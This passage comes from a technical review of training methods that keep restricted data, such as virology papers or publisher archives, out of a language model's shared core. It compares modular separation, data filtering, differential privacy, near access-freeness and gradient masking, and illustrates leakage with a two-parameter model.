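where bᵢ is a negative constant that makes the router more selective. Each owner trains its own row along with its expert, starting from the average embedding of a sample of its documents. The owner's data can therefore change one expert and one row, and deleting both leaves the public model as it was. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that the row reveals the average embedding of the private data. The owner goes on to fine-tune the row, so what others receive is not exactly that average, but it could still reveal something about the data until the developer deletes it.

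An optional last step lets restricted data affect more of the router. Each owner trains a classifier to tell its own documents from public ones, and uses it to select the public documents that most resemble its data. The developer then tunes all the router's rows on these selections, including the row for the public model. The tuning uses only public documents, but the restricted data determined which ones. If the owner of the mathematics data later withdraws, deleting the mathematics expert doesn't remove that data's influence on the other rows. This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' requirement that removing a module must guarantee complete removal of its data. The developer could repeat the tuning without the mathematics selection, or skip it with little loss in performance, since it raised the average score on 31 tasks only from 51.3 to 52.4.

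Merging layers lets restricted data affect the shared parameters directly. In BTX, a method that Shi and colleagues used for comparison, each owner trains a whole model. The developer then keeps the MLPs as separate experts but averages the attention layers. Every owner's data affects the averaged layers, and deleting an expert doesn't remove that effect. DEMix, an older design with one expert per domain, has a similar weakness because text from every domain updates its shared parameters.

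Bourtoule and colleagues avoid shared parameters with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the training set into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. The developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving a copy before each new slice. To remove a document, the developer returns to the copy saved before the slice containing it and retrains that model from there without the document. If a publisher's archive had its own shard, the developer could remove the archive by dropping one model from the vote.

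*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's exact guarantee holds only if the deletion requests do not depend on the published models. This limit matters when people ask for deletion after seeing what a model reveals, but much less for an archive that the developer set apart from the start.

### What separation costs

Separate models learn less because each sees less data. On two simple classification tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues made deletion 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, deletion was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting every shard from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but the models then share a core again, with separately trained additions.

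DEMix did badly for a related reason. In Roland and colleagues' experiment on children's stories, it had a compute ratio of 0.18 on the restricted topics it was meant to keep and 0.25 on permitted stories. They explain that each expert has to learn basic language separately, often from very little text. This explanation fits the small restricted topics, but the expert for permitted stories learned from 44 of the 48 topics. It may have been too small, since DEMix makes all its experts the same size.

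Filtering avoids both problems but needs a full training run for every access profile. In Roland and colleagues' test, that meant training and storing five models. A frozen core reduces this to one main run plus the adapters. In the children's-stories experiment, however, every single-run method had the same compute budget, so training the adapters left less for the core. The core's compute ratio on permitted stories was 0.84, against 0.96 for filtering and 0.94 for GRAM. On removed topics it was 0.69, against 0.78 for filtering. Neither the core nor the filtered model was trained on those topics, so leakage cannot explain the difference. The core probably scored lower because it had less training. A low score on a removed topic therefore doesn't always mean a better shield.

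At 800 million parameters, with restricted data making up 1% of the total, frozen cores with adapters performed about as well as filtering and GRAM. Roland and colleagues caution that small restricted datasets and single-pass training favour low-rank adapters, which may lack the capacity for larger bodies of knowledge. The form of the module seems to matter less, since results barely changed when they replaced the adapters with small MLPs in a 100-million-parameter model.

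Combining adapters is harder. A lab cleared for both virology and cybersecurity would need both adapters, so the layer would use W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, even though each adapter was trained with only the core. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four adapters, performance was worse in every category than with the virology adapter by itself. GRAM's modules did not have this problem, and Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. *PermDoRA* (2026) tested whether it helps to make the adapters' changes to the weights point in unrelated directions. It found no consistent advantage, which suggests that the adapters interfere through the network's nonlinear steps.

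Tiwari and colleagues got better results by running the adapters separately and averaging their predictions than by merging the adapters' parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on text from the fifty Reddit forums. With every forum accessible, averaging predictions reduced perplexity by 38% compared with a model trained on public data only, while merging reduced it by 29%. An ordinary model fine-tuned on all fifty forums together reduced it by 48%, so separation lost about a fifth of the possible gain. Averaging predictions also requires running the model three times for each query, once for each adapter the gate selects.

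Whether FlexOlmo scores below a jointly trained model depends on whether the two are matched on data or on compute. In the four-expert trial, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after router tuning. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same data scored 51.5 but used about twice the training compute. With equal compute and half the data, the joint model scored 46.3, so training the experts separately did not lower the score in that comparison. Memory is a bigger problem, because each data owner adds a full-size expert. *FlexMoRE* (2026) proposes replacing some of these experts with low-rank ones.

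Separation also prevents the core from gaining any general benefit from the restricted data. In Roland and colleagues' 400-million-parameter experiment, a model filtered with perfect labels had a compute ratio of 0.92 on general text. With half the labels missing, the ratio was 0.99. They think the restricted papers the model was trained on by mistake also helped with ordinary text, which would be a large effect for so little data.

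### Restricted text on the permitted side

Those mistakes are the main objection to separation. Guarantees of this kind hold only for the data as labelled. If the labelling misses a virology paper, the core trains on it in full as permitted data, and freezing the core afterwards only preserves what it learned. With half the labels missing, Roland and colleagues' frozen core therefore did no better on removed subjects than filtering did, and much worse than GRAM.

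FlexOlmo depends on labels in the same way. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news articles from the web text, so any article it missed stayed in the public model's training data. The public model scored 76.0 at writing news, close to the news expert's 77.7. General writing skill may explain most of the public model's score, but keeping the two training stages apart doesn't rule out missed articles as a cause.

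Some restricted passages are too short for document labels to catch. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English documents that only occasionally contained a French phrase. Web pages about other subjects could contain a few sentences of virology.

Defenders of separation reply that developers should build better filters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one that searches for keywords first and passes documents with two or more matches to a small trained classifier. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the compute used to train the model, so compute is not much of an obstacle. But this filter, like any document filter, must keep or discard each document as a whole.

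Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, with medicine as the restricted subject and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model's loss on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable decline in performance on permitted subjects. Because these comparisons are with an unfiltered model, they don't show how much of the remaining medical knowledge came from tokens that the filter missed.

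Rathi and Radford tested two ways of filtering tokens, and only the second fits the separation view. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The medical tokens serve as context for the permitted tokens that follow, so they can affect the core through the updates on those permitted tokens. The second method replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. This method produced the 1/7,000 figure.

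They also found that a poor classifier can still work well if the developer sets it to flag more text and has enough compute for training, but the filter then removes more permitted text. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses a subject, also treats missed documents as an unresolved problem and does not test how much classifier quality matters.

Better filters shift the need for measurement from the core to the classifier. The publisher can list its own documents, so the developer has to search the web text only for copies and quotations of them. The biosecurity team has no list of every passage that teaches virology, so someone has to estimate how much of that material the filter missed and left in the core's training data.

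## The view that leakage needs a proven bound: differential privacy

Supporters of a proven bound object that testing the finished core covers only the attacks someone thought to run. They want a mathematical limit on how much restricted data can change the core, and differential privacy is the standard way to get one.

Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, explains that the definition covers attackers who have any outside information, including close knowledge of their target, and who use any computing strategy. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, allow for an attacker who knows the training method, holds the finished parameters and controls the rest of the training data. The same limit therefore applies to future membership tests as to today's.

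The limit also holds after later processing. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proves that no further procedure can make two training results easier to tell apart, as long as it doesn't go back to the protected data. The limit therefore stays the same however many times users query the core, and even if they compress it or fine-tune it on public text. This matters most to a developer who publishes the core's parameters, because nobody can take them back.

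### A limit on every possible test

Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one unit of data, such as one sequence of 1,024 tokens. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any property of the finished core, such as passing a virology exam. Suppose ε is 2 and a core trained without the sequence passes with probability 0.001. A core trained with the sequence then passes with probability at most about 0.0074 + δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, and the core has no leakage from that sequence.

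Vadhan interprets δ as an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure, and δ has to be very small. A procedure that publishes a random record from a dataset of n records half of the time satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and a δ of only 1/(2n). Developers therefore aim for a δ below 1/n.

The definition also limits membership tests. Suppose an attacker examines a core and guesses whether a certain sequence was in its training data. The false positive rate is how often the attacker says yes when it was not, and the true positive rate is how often the attacker says yes when it was. Taking S to be the cores that get a yes,

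true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

With a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate can be at most about 1.1% when ε is 0.1, and 7.4% when ε is 2. When ε is 5, this inequality gives a limit above 100%. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, but it is still 99.3% when ε is 5. If a test exceeds the limit for some ε, the true ε must be larger.

### Clipping, noise and random batches

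The usual way to meet the definition is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training that Abadi and colleagues set out. At each step, the procedure includes each training example in the batch with a small probability q. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for every example and clips it, which means shortening it to a fixed length C if it is longer. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the expected batch size B:

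clip(gᵢ) = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

update direction = (1/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

If C is 1, clipping shortens a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.4 unchanged, so one example can move the sum by at most 1, however unusual it is. The noise, drawn independently for each parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Random sampling also helps, because any one example is missing from most batches and the attacker doesn't know which ones.

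The amount of noise added does not depend on the batch size, so dividing by a larger batch size leaves less noise in the average gradient. *VaultGemma* used about 518,000 sequences per batch for 100,000 steps, with σ at about 0.61. After division by the batch size, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of about 0.0000012 C. Across a billion parameters, the noise vector is about 0.04 C long, while the average of the clipped gradients can be up to C long.

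Clipping and noise have side effects even in large runs. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists lower accuracy, high sensitivity to settings such as the clipping length and learning rate, and a tendency to amplify existing biases.

### What an accountant adds up

Each step reveals only a little about an example, but training takes thousands of steps. A privacy accountant is a calculation that totals the effect. It starts from the privacy loss of an outcome o, which is

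L(o) = ln(Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o])

An outcome that is twice as likely with the sequence as without it has a privacy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Each step draws fresh noise, so the probability ratios multiply across steps and the losses add. Basic composition adds the worst-case loss of every step, so 10,000 steps with an ε of 0.01 each give a total ε of 100.

That total is far too pessimistic because the noise makes the losses partly cancel, which Gaussian accounting takes into account. Dong and colleagues call a procedure μ-Gaussian private if telling D from D′ is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. In the simplest case, where the example is used in every step, T steps with the same μ combine to μ√T, so 10,000 steps at 0.01 give 1 instead of 100. Dong and colleagues consider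 a μ of 0.5 reasonably private. At a μ of 6, an attacker can keep both the false positive and false negative rates at about 0.1%.

Rényi accounting tracks averages of e^(λL) for several values of λ. The logarithms of these averages add up across steps, and a formula converts the totals into ε and δ. Abadi and colleagues introduced an early version, the moments accountant. For 10,000 steps with 1% sampling, a σ of 4 and a δ of 0.00001, it gave an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) turned this kind of average into a privacy definition, which also holds after later processing.

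The most exact common method keeps the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss. The accountant computes this privacy loss distribution for each step, using the worst possible pair of datasets, then combines the steps by convolution to get the distribution of the total loss, L. The δ for any chosen ε is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)) over that distribution. *VaultGemma* used this method to compute its guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

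All these methods cover only the uses of data that the developer enters into the calculation. VaultGemma's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, came from earlier models and was not differentially private, so the guarantee does not cover the text used to build it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) calls the pitfalls of putting the mathematics into practice "privacy hazards". One such hazard for a shielded core would be choosing learning rates by their results on virology.

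### Where the noise would go in a shielded core

In GRAM, about half of the virology batches update the core directly. A developer could clip the core's gradients from those batches and add noise to them, while training the module normally. The noise would not weaken the module, but the bound would cover only what the core learns directly from the virology batches. The module, trained without noise, could still affect what the core learns from web text if it is active during that training.

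Adding noise to every core update would close that gap, but it would take an impractical amount of noise. In ordinary DP-SGD, removing one example changes only one gradient in a batch, whereas removing one virology sequence here changes the module, which can alter the gradient of every web page in the batch. In the worst case, the average gradient could move by 2C, twice the clipping norm, so the noise can't shrink as the batch grows. For an 800-million-parameter core, even VaultGemma's σ would give noise about 35,000 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. Removing one sequence would normally change the module very little, but DP-SGD doesn't guarantee this when the module trains without noise.

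It is better to add noise to the module's own training and to any virology gradients that go directly to the core. Whatever the core later learns from web text with the module switched on then counts as post-processing, because it depends on the virology papers only through parameters that already carry the noise. The developer therefore doesn't need to list the indirect paths, or to clip or add noise to the core's updates from permitted text.

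This choice makes the module harder to train well. Roland and colleagues' virology module has about 49 million parameters and only about 39,000 training sequences. With batches of 1% of the corpus and VaultGemma's σ, the noise would be about 11 C long, compared with 0.04 C in VaultGemma. The comparison overstates the damage, since most of the noise points in directions unrelated to the gradient and some of it averages out over many steps. But the corpus is too small for the very large batches that made VaultGemma possible. Using all 39,000 sequences in every step would reduce the noise in the average but lose the protection from random sampling, so the developer would need a larger σ.

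Extra compute may not help much either. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to results from models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, trained at 18 noise levels. It found that more compute sometimes brings little or no improvement unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε, and that the best model size under differential privacy is typically at least ten times smaller than without it. These models learned to fill in masked words, but a virology module would have the same problem because its corpus is small and fixed.

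A developer could avoid giving the vetted lab a noisy module by training two. The developer would train the first with differential privacy, alongside the core, during the main run, then freeze the core, discard that module and train a second on the same papers without noise. The core would keep its bound because the second module never affects it. The first module would serve only to preserve a possible benefit of joint training, such as absorption of unlabelled papers. It is an open question whether a module that noisy would absorb anything.

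### From one sequence to the whole corpus

The guarantee so far covers single sequences, but the biosecurity team wants to limit the effect of the entire virology corpus. Its forty million tokens make about 39,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. When δ is zero, removing one sequence can change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing k sequences can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). With an ε of 2 per sequence, for example, the exponent for the corpus is about 78,000. The factor e^78,000 has almost 34,000 digits, so the limit is too loose to rule out any observable effect.

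With a positive δ, the position is worse. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, gives the general rule:

(ε, δ) for one sequence becomes (kε, k · e^(kε) · δ) for k sequences

The second term soon exceeds 1, and a guarantee with a δ of 1 puts no limit on leakage. Gaussian accounting uses a simpler rule that replaces μ with kμ. An ε of 2 with a δ of about 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of 0.5. The table applies the general rule to VaultGemma's guarantee and the Gaussian rule to a μ of 0.5.

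| Sequences in the group | Tokens | ε by the general rule | δ by the general rule | μ by the Gaussian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 |
| 7 | about 7,000 | 14 | 0.0009 | 3.5 |
| 12 | about 12,000 | 24 | more than 1 | 6 |
| 39,000 | 40 million | 78,000 | more than 1 | about 19,500 |

A single long paper can therefore lose its protection. Repeating a text has the same effect. VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit, so a one-sequence text that appeared seven times would have only the weak guarantee in the second row.

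Tighter accounting helps with small groups. Ganesh calculates a group's privacy loss distribution directly, taking into account that only a few of its members usually land in the same batch. In a test with 2,000 steps and 1% sampling, ε grew roughly in proportion to group size, even when it reached about 50. The general rule gave exponential growth over the same range, and at σ = 1 a standard library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. But Ganesh also uses kε as a lower limit on the true value for a group of size k, and even with proportional growth, an ε of 2 for one sequence becomes 78,000 for 39,000 sequences.

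The usual accounting assumes an attacker sees the model after every step, but the developer may publish only the last one, which could also allow a lower ε. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example in which using this fact lowers ε from 0.806 to 0.291, but the example has a very simple loss function. For non-convex losses in general, which include those of neural networks, the paper describes the usual accounting as already tight. Ganesh conjectures that any gain there would be marginal or zero. Even a threefold reduction like the example's would leave the corpus with an ε of 26,000.

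An ε of 2 for the whole corpus would require an ε of about 0.00005 per sequence. Vadhan notes that differential privacy stops being useful when ε falls below one over the number of records, here about 0.000026, because the result then hardly depends on the data. This is close to the goal for a shielded core, although it would be a failure for a hospital that wants to learn from its patients' records. An ε that small would also make the private module almost useless.

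An ε of 78,000 does not show that a core has learned any virology. Ablation tests may show that it has learned none, and they would be better evidence than a bound too loose to rule anything out. But someone who holds the proven-bound view can't count those tests as proof, and a guarantee for single sequences doesn't prove that the core has learned no virology either.

### What many papers have in common

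A deeper problem is that differential privacy is meant to let a model learn facts that many records share. According to Dwork's *Differential Privacy*, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork showed that this is impossible in general, and proposed instead limiting the added risk a person runs by being in the database.

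In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) illustrate the difference with a study that finds smoking causes cancer. The finding may raise a smoker's insurance premiums, but Dwork and Roth do not count it as a leak because the study would have reached it without that smoker's records. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same point about an older approach, which compares what an attacker knows before and after a release and so counts any general knowledge gained from the data as a privacy violation.

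The biosecurity team needs the shield to keep out general knowledge. Suppose 1,000 sequences in a batch teach the same fact about how a virus stays latent, and their clipped gradients all push the model in the same direction. Together they can push it by up to 1,000 C, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.61 C at VaultGemma's setting. A sample number that appears in only one sequence can push the model by at most C, and the noise largely hides it. DP-SGD therefore protects details specific to one paper but lets the model learn findings that many papers share. Vadhan proves, for δ = 0 and a small ε, that whatever an attacker learns about one individual, the attacker could have learned from the rest of the dataset, which for a virology paper includes all the other virology papers.

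The publisher is in a better position because copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. A guarantee that hides individual wording but lets the model learn shared facts is therefore close to what a publisher needs. The guarantee still has to cover each article as a whole, including copies and quotations of it elsewhere in the training data.

### Larger units and narrower protection

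The usual answer to the group problem is to choose a larger unit from the start. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) does this for the Enron emails, a public collection of an energy company's messages. At each step, the procedure samples some users, averages the loss over a limited number of each user's messages, clips the resulting gradient and adds noise. A user with thousands of messages then has no more influence on a step than a user with ten, and the guarantee covers everything each user wrote.

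A developer could treat each virology paper, laboratory or publisher as a unit in the same way. That would leave fewer units, since 40 million tokens might come from only 5,000 papers (at 8,000 tokens each) and far fewer publishers. McKenna and colleagues measure the size of a private dataset by the number of contributors rather than the number of examples. With hundreds of publishers, a module could still learn what their archives have in common. If one publisher supplies the whole corpus, there are no other archives to mask its contribution.

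The largest unit is the whole subject, in which case D includes the virology corpus and D′ does not. An ε of 2 would then limit how much P(with) and P(without) can differ, which is what the biosecurity team wants. But if the noise goes into the module's training, the same limit applies to the module. If a module that never saw the papers has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a hard virology exam, a module trained on them has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance, plus δ. No module can satisfy that limit and also be a useful virology tool. The developer would have to train the useful module after freezing the core, and separate training would then give exactly zero leakage from labelled data without any noise.

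A second reply is to make differential privacy less demanding by protecting only the restricted data. D and D′ may then differ only in virology papers, so web text needs no clipping or noise of its own. *VaultGemma* argues that a similar shortcut, training a model normally and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning, creates a false sense of security because the model may already have memorised sensitive text. That criticism has less force for a shielded core, which is free to learn from permitted text. It still applies to virology papers that the labelling missed, since those would train the core with no protection. Protecting every sequence, as VaultGemma does, would cover the missed papers too, but the guarantee would apply only to each sequence separately.

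Noise harms performance much less when restricted data determine only a few numbers. In the Enron work, the private emails influence the weights for mixing public datasets, so noise is needed only for those weights. Developers could use the same method for some awkward cases from the separation view, such as choosing a learning rate by its results on virology or tuning a router on public documents that resemble restricted ones. That would limit the influence of those choices without adding noise to millions of parameters.

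### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a bound on a model's outputs instead of its parameters. Their definition, near access-freeness, compares a model p with a safe model that trained without access to a copyrighted work C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work C and every possible output y,

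p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

This is the strict version of the definition, and a looser one limits an average instead. If the safe model would reproduce a passage with a probability of one in a billion and k is 10 bits, the probability that p reproduces it is at most about one in a million. The bound also applies to sets of outputs, such as all texts that closely resemble C.

The method needs no noise. Vyas and colleagues split the training data in half so that each protected work is in only one half, then train one model, q₁, on the first half and another, q₂, on the second. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of q₁(y | x) and q₂(y | x). In their example, each model recites a different memorised work half the time and otherwise behaves the same as the other. The combined model never recites either work, because one of the two models gives it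 zero probability. In this example k is 1 bit, and in general it is at most −log₂(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' answers to the prompt. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

Vyas and colleagues consider single works, but the inequality would also hold if C were the whole virology corpus and the safe model were a filtered model. It would then limit the chance of a dangerous answer, whether or not the wording came from a paper, and the group problem would not arise. But the bound would be weakest on specialist questions, because that is where the outputs of a model trained on virology and a model trained without it differ most. At a TV of 0.999, k is about 10 bits.

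A second algorithm takes any model, such as a shielded core, and rejects an answer if the model assigns it more than 2^k times the probability that the safe model does. Rejecting answers raises the proven bound from k to k + log₂(1/ν), where ν is the share of answers that pass. The safe model here would be the filtered model, which the developer would have to train and run alongside the core for every answer. That makes sense only if the core is noticeably better than the filtered model at permitted tasks.

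This protection ends when someone obtains the parameters. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its entire training set in its weights and still satisfy their definition, as long as it never produced the protected text. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a user who can fine-tune the core.

Near access-freeness may fail even against users who can only send prompts. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that for any positive k, some near access-free models allow a user to reconstruct the whole training set, because each answer may reveal up to k bits and the user can keep asking. Cohen also constructs a case in which the half-and-half method outputs a training text word for word when the prompt contains only that text's ideas. These models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings.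 But the proofs show that the definition alone does not limit total leakage over many prompts. Under differential privacy, prompting the model counts as processing after training, so the limit does not grow with the number of prompts.

Cohen offers a different copyright guarantee and proves that differential privacy provides it under one condition: each copyrighted work may have contributed to at most one item in the dataset. The guarantee protects users who would rarely copy a work if the model had never seen it. Their chance of copying with the actual model is at most about e^ε · N times their chance with a model that had never seen the work, where N is the number of copyrighted works behind the dataset. With an ε of 5 and 200,000 works, that factor is about 30 million, so if the chance without the work is one in a billion, the guarantee limits the actual chance to about 3%. Cohen describes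 the result as mostly of theoretical interest for this reason. The one-item condition is also hard for a publisher to meet if other sites quote its articles.

### How far private pretraining has come

VaultGemma, released in 2025 with a billion parameters, was then the largest open-weight private model. According to McKenna and colleagues, the largest private models before it had hundreds of millions of parameters. VaultGemma's developers trained it on the data mixture of an ordinary Gemma 2 model, about 13 trillion tokens, using 2,048 specialised chips. They chose the model size and batch size by extending McKenna and colleagues' method, and the final loss was within 1% of their prediction.

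VaultGemma's abilities are roughly those of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and fall well short of those of Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size trained without differential privacy. The gap varies a lot between tests. On SIQA, which tests social common sense, VaultGemma scored 46.2 and Gemma 3 scored 49.3. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the scores were 11.2 and 39.8. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap. Even so, the large gap in factual recall is a bad sign for a virology module trained with differential privacy, which would have to learn specialist facts from far fewer sequences.

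The developers also tested for memorised text by giving each model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50, allowing for small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some passages, but VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect.

Two papers from 2026 look at narrower questions. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* uses private data to decide which public data a model should learn from, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* examines how privacy relates to a model's tendency to make things up. A vetted lab could be worse off with a module that makes up facts about virology than with one that knows less about it.

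## How restricted data can reach the core without a direct gradient

Differential privacy limits leakage by adding noise. A gradient mask can remove leakage altogether, with no noise, because under five conditions the core comes out identical to a filtered reference model trained from the same seed:

1. Restricted batches leave every core parameter unchanged, including embeddings, biases and normalisation weights.
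2. Every module is off whenever a permitted batch updates the core.
3. The core has its own optimiser state, and the clipping of its gradients ignores the modules.
4. The order of the permitted batches, the learning rates, the tokeniser, the core's design and the random numbers it uses do not depend on restricted data.
5. The permitted data contain no restricted text and nothing derived from it.

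### Why the shield is perfect under these conditions

The proof shows by induction that two training runs start out equal and that no step can make them differ. Suppose a developer trains a shielded model and a filtered reference that skips the restricted batches. Let c(k) be the core's parameters after k permitted batches, and let s(k) be its optimiser state (the running averages of past gradients and the step count). Let c′(k) and s′(k) be the corresponding values for the reference.

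Before training, c(0) = c′(0) and s(0) = s′(0), because both models come from the same seed. Now suppose the two still match after k permitted batches. Any restricted batches that come next change only the modules. When the next permitted batch x arrives, the modules are off, so the core's gradient depends only on c(k) and x. With learning rate η, the optimiser applies its update rule U:

(c(k+1), s(k+1)) = U(c(k), s(k), x, η)

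The reference applies the same rule to the same four inputs, so the two cores match after every permitted batch, regardless of what the modules have learned.

This argument holds even if the permitted data includes a virology paper by mistake. Both cores then learn from the paper and still match, but the reference has now been trained on restricted text, which is why the list includes clean permitted data.

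Developers can also use the proof to test their code with little compute. They can train a small model twice from the same seed for a few hundred steps, once with the restricted batches and once without, on hardware set up to give repeatable results. If the two cores differ by even one bit, the code has broken one of the proof's conditions. The test needs no statistics, but it can't detect mislabelled text or design choices that both runs share.

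When all the conditions hold, masking amounts to separate training. The developer could move every restricted batch to the end of the run and get exactly the same core. Only the module would differ, because in the mixed run it trains alongside an unfinished core. The conditions also rule out absorption, which needs the module to be active while unlabelled text trains the core. Routing can therefore benefit the core more than separate training would only if at least one condition is broken.

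### How the published methods compare

SGTM does not follow the rule about switching modules off. Shilov and colleagues left the module on for 90% of the permitted Wikipedia articles and, in their bilingual experiment, for 75% of the English stories. They also let restricted text update the normalisation weights and, in the bilingual experiment, the embeddings.

GRAM breaks the same rule whenever p_cr is above zero, and p_as lets restricted batches update the core directly. With both probabilities at zero, it would come close to a perfect shield, because Roland and colleagues count embeddings and normalisation layers as part of the core and give the core its own optimiser. They haven't reported results with both at zero. They held p_cr at 0.5 while varying p_as, and p_as at 0.3 while varying p_cr.

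Even then, the amount of restricted data, though not its content, would affect how long the core trains. Roland and colleagues kept total compute equal across methods, so when they sampled the restricted subjects three or four times as often, they sampled less permitted text. For the 800-million-parameter model, the reduction was about 360 million tokens, or 2% of the permitted data. A reference model trained on the same shortened schedule would remove the difference.

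Ghosal and colleagues did not design NULLs to meet the conditions, since they let every document update the core neurons, the attention layers and the embeddings. Cloud and colleagues' original method does not meet them either, because its module is always on and its mask covers only some layers.

In all these methods, the core learns from at least some permitted text while a module is active. Restricted data can therefore still affect the core, even though the mask works as designed on every restricted batch.

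### A model with two parameters

A two-parameter model illustrates how this happens. The core is a number a, and the module is a number b. The model predicts a with the module off and a + b with it on. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each active parameter is the prediction minus the target. The target is 1 on permitted data and t on restricted data, and training steps on the two kinds of data are equally common.

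A restricted step runs with the module on and updates only b, as a strict mask requires. With probability p, a permitted step also runs with the module on, and it updates both a and b. Otherwise it runs with the module off and updates only a.

Two steps are enough to produce a leak. Start with a = 1 and b = 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and t = 3. A restricted step predicts 1, which is 2 too low, so b rises to 0.2 and a stays at 1. Suppose the next step uses permitted data with the module on. The prediction is now 1.2, which is 0.2 too high, so a falls to 0.98. If t had been 5, b would have risen to 0.4 and a would have fallen to 0.96. The core's value, a, now depends on t even though the restricted step never updated it.

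Over a long run with a small learning rate, a and b settle where their average updates are zero:

a − 1 + p·b = 0
(a + b − t) + p·(a + b − 1) = 0

Solving these two equations for a gives

a = 1 − p(t − 1) / (1 − p²)

| p | t | Core alone (a) | With module (a + b) | Core's loss on permitted data | Core's loss on restricted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 8.00 |
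| 0.2 | 3 | 0.583 | 2.667 | 0.087 | 2.92 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.167 | 4.333 | 0.347 | 11.68 |

With p = 0, the core settles at 1 for every t, as a filtered model would. With p = 0.2, it settles below 1 because it compensates for a module that pushes predictions too high on permitted data. Anyone who knows p can then calculate t exactly from the core alone, using t = 1 + (1 − a)(1 − p²)/p.

But the core has become worse at predicting t. When t is 3, its loss on restricted data is 2.92, compared with 2.00 for a filtered model. In an ablation test based only on this loss, the leaky core would appear better shielded than the filtered model, even though it contains a perfect trace of the restricted data. The core has gained no capability from that trace, and it also performs worse on permitted data.

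The example exaggerates the effect in two ways. First, restricted data are usually rare. With one restricted step for every hundred permitted ones, a settles at 0.976 for t = 3 instead of 0.583. Second, a real module's output depends on the text, whereas b adds the same amount to every prediction. If the two kinds of step were equally common but the module added only a tenth as much on permitted data as on restricted data, a would settle at 0.959. If it added nothing on permitted data, a would stay at 1. The leak in a real model should therefore depend on how much a module trained on virology changes the predictions on ordinary web text.

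The example also can't show whether a larger core could gain something useful by this path, because a core with one parameter can only compensate for the module. In a network with millions of parameters, the module might change the vectors that later layers receive, and those layers might learn features from web text that also happen to be useful for virology.

The closest real measurement is Roland and colleagues' sweep of p_cr on children's stories. As p_cr rose from 0 to 1, the core's compute ratio on removed topics fell from 0.77 to 0.71, so switching modules on more often did not make the core better at those topics. The core also became worse at permitted stories. The two-parameter model predicts the direction of both changes, but a core that had come to depend on its modules would show the same pattern. All these runs had p_as at 0.3, so restricted stories were also updating the core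 directly. The sweep therefore provides little evidence about whether the core keeps a trace of the restricted stories.

### Other paths into the core

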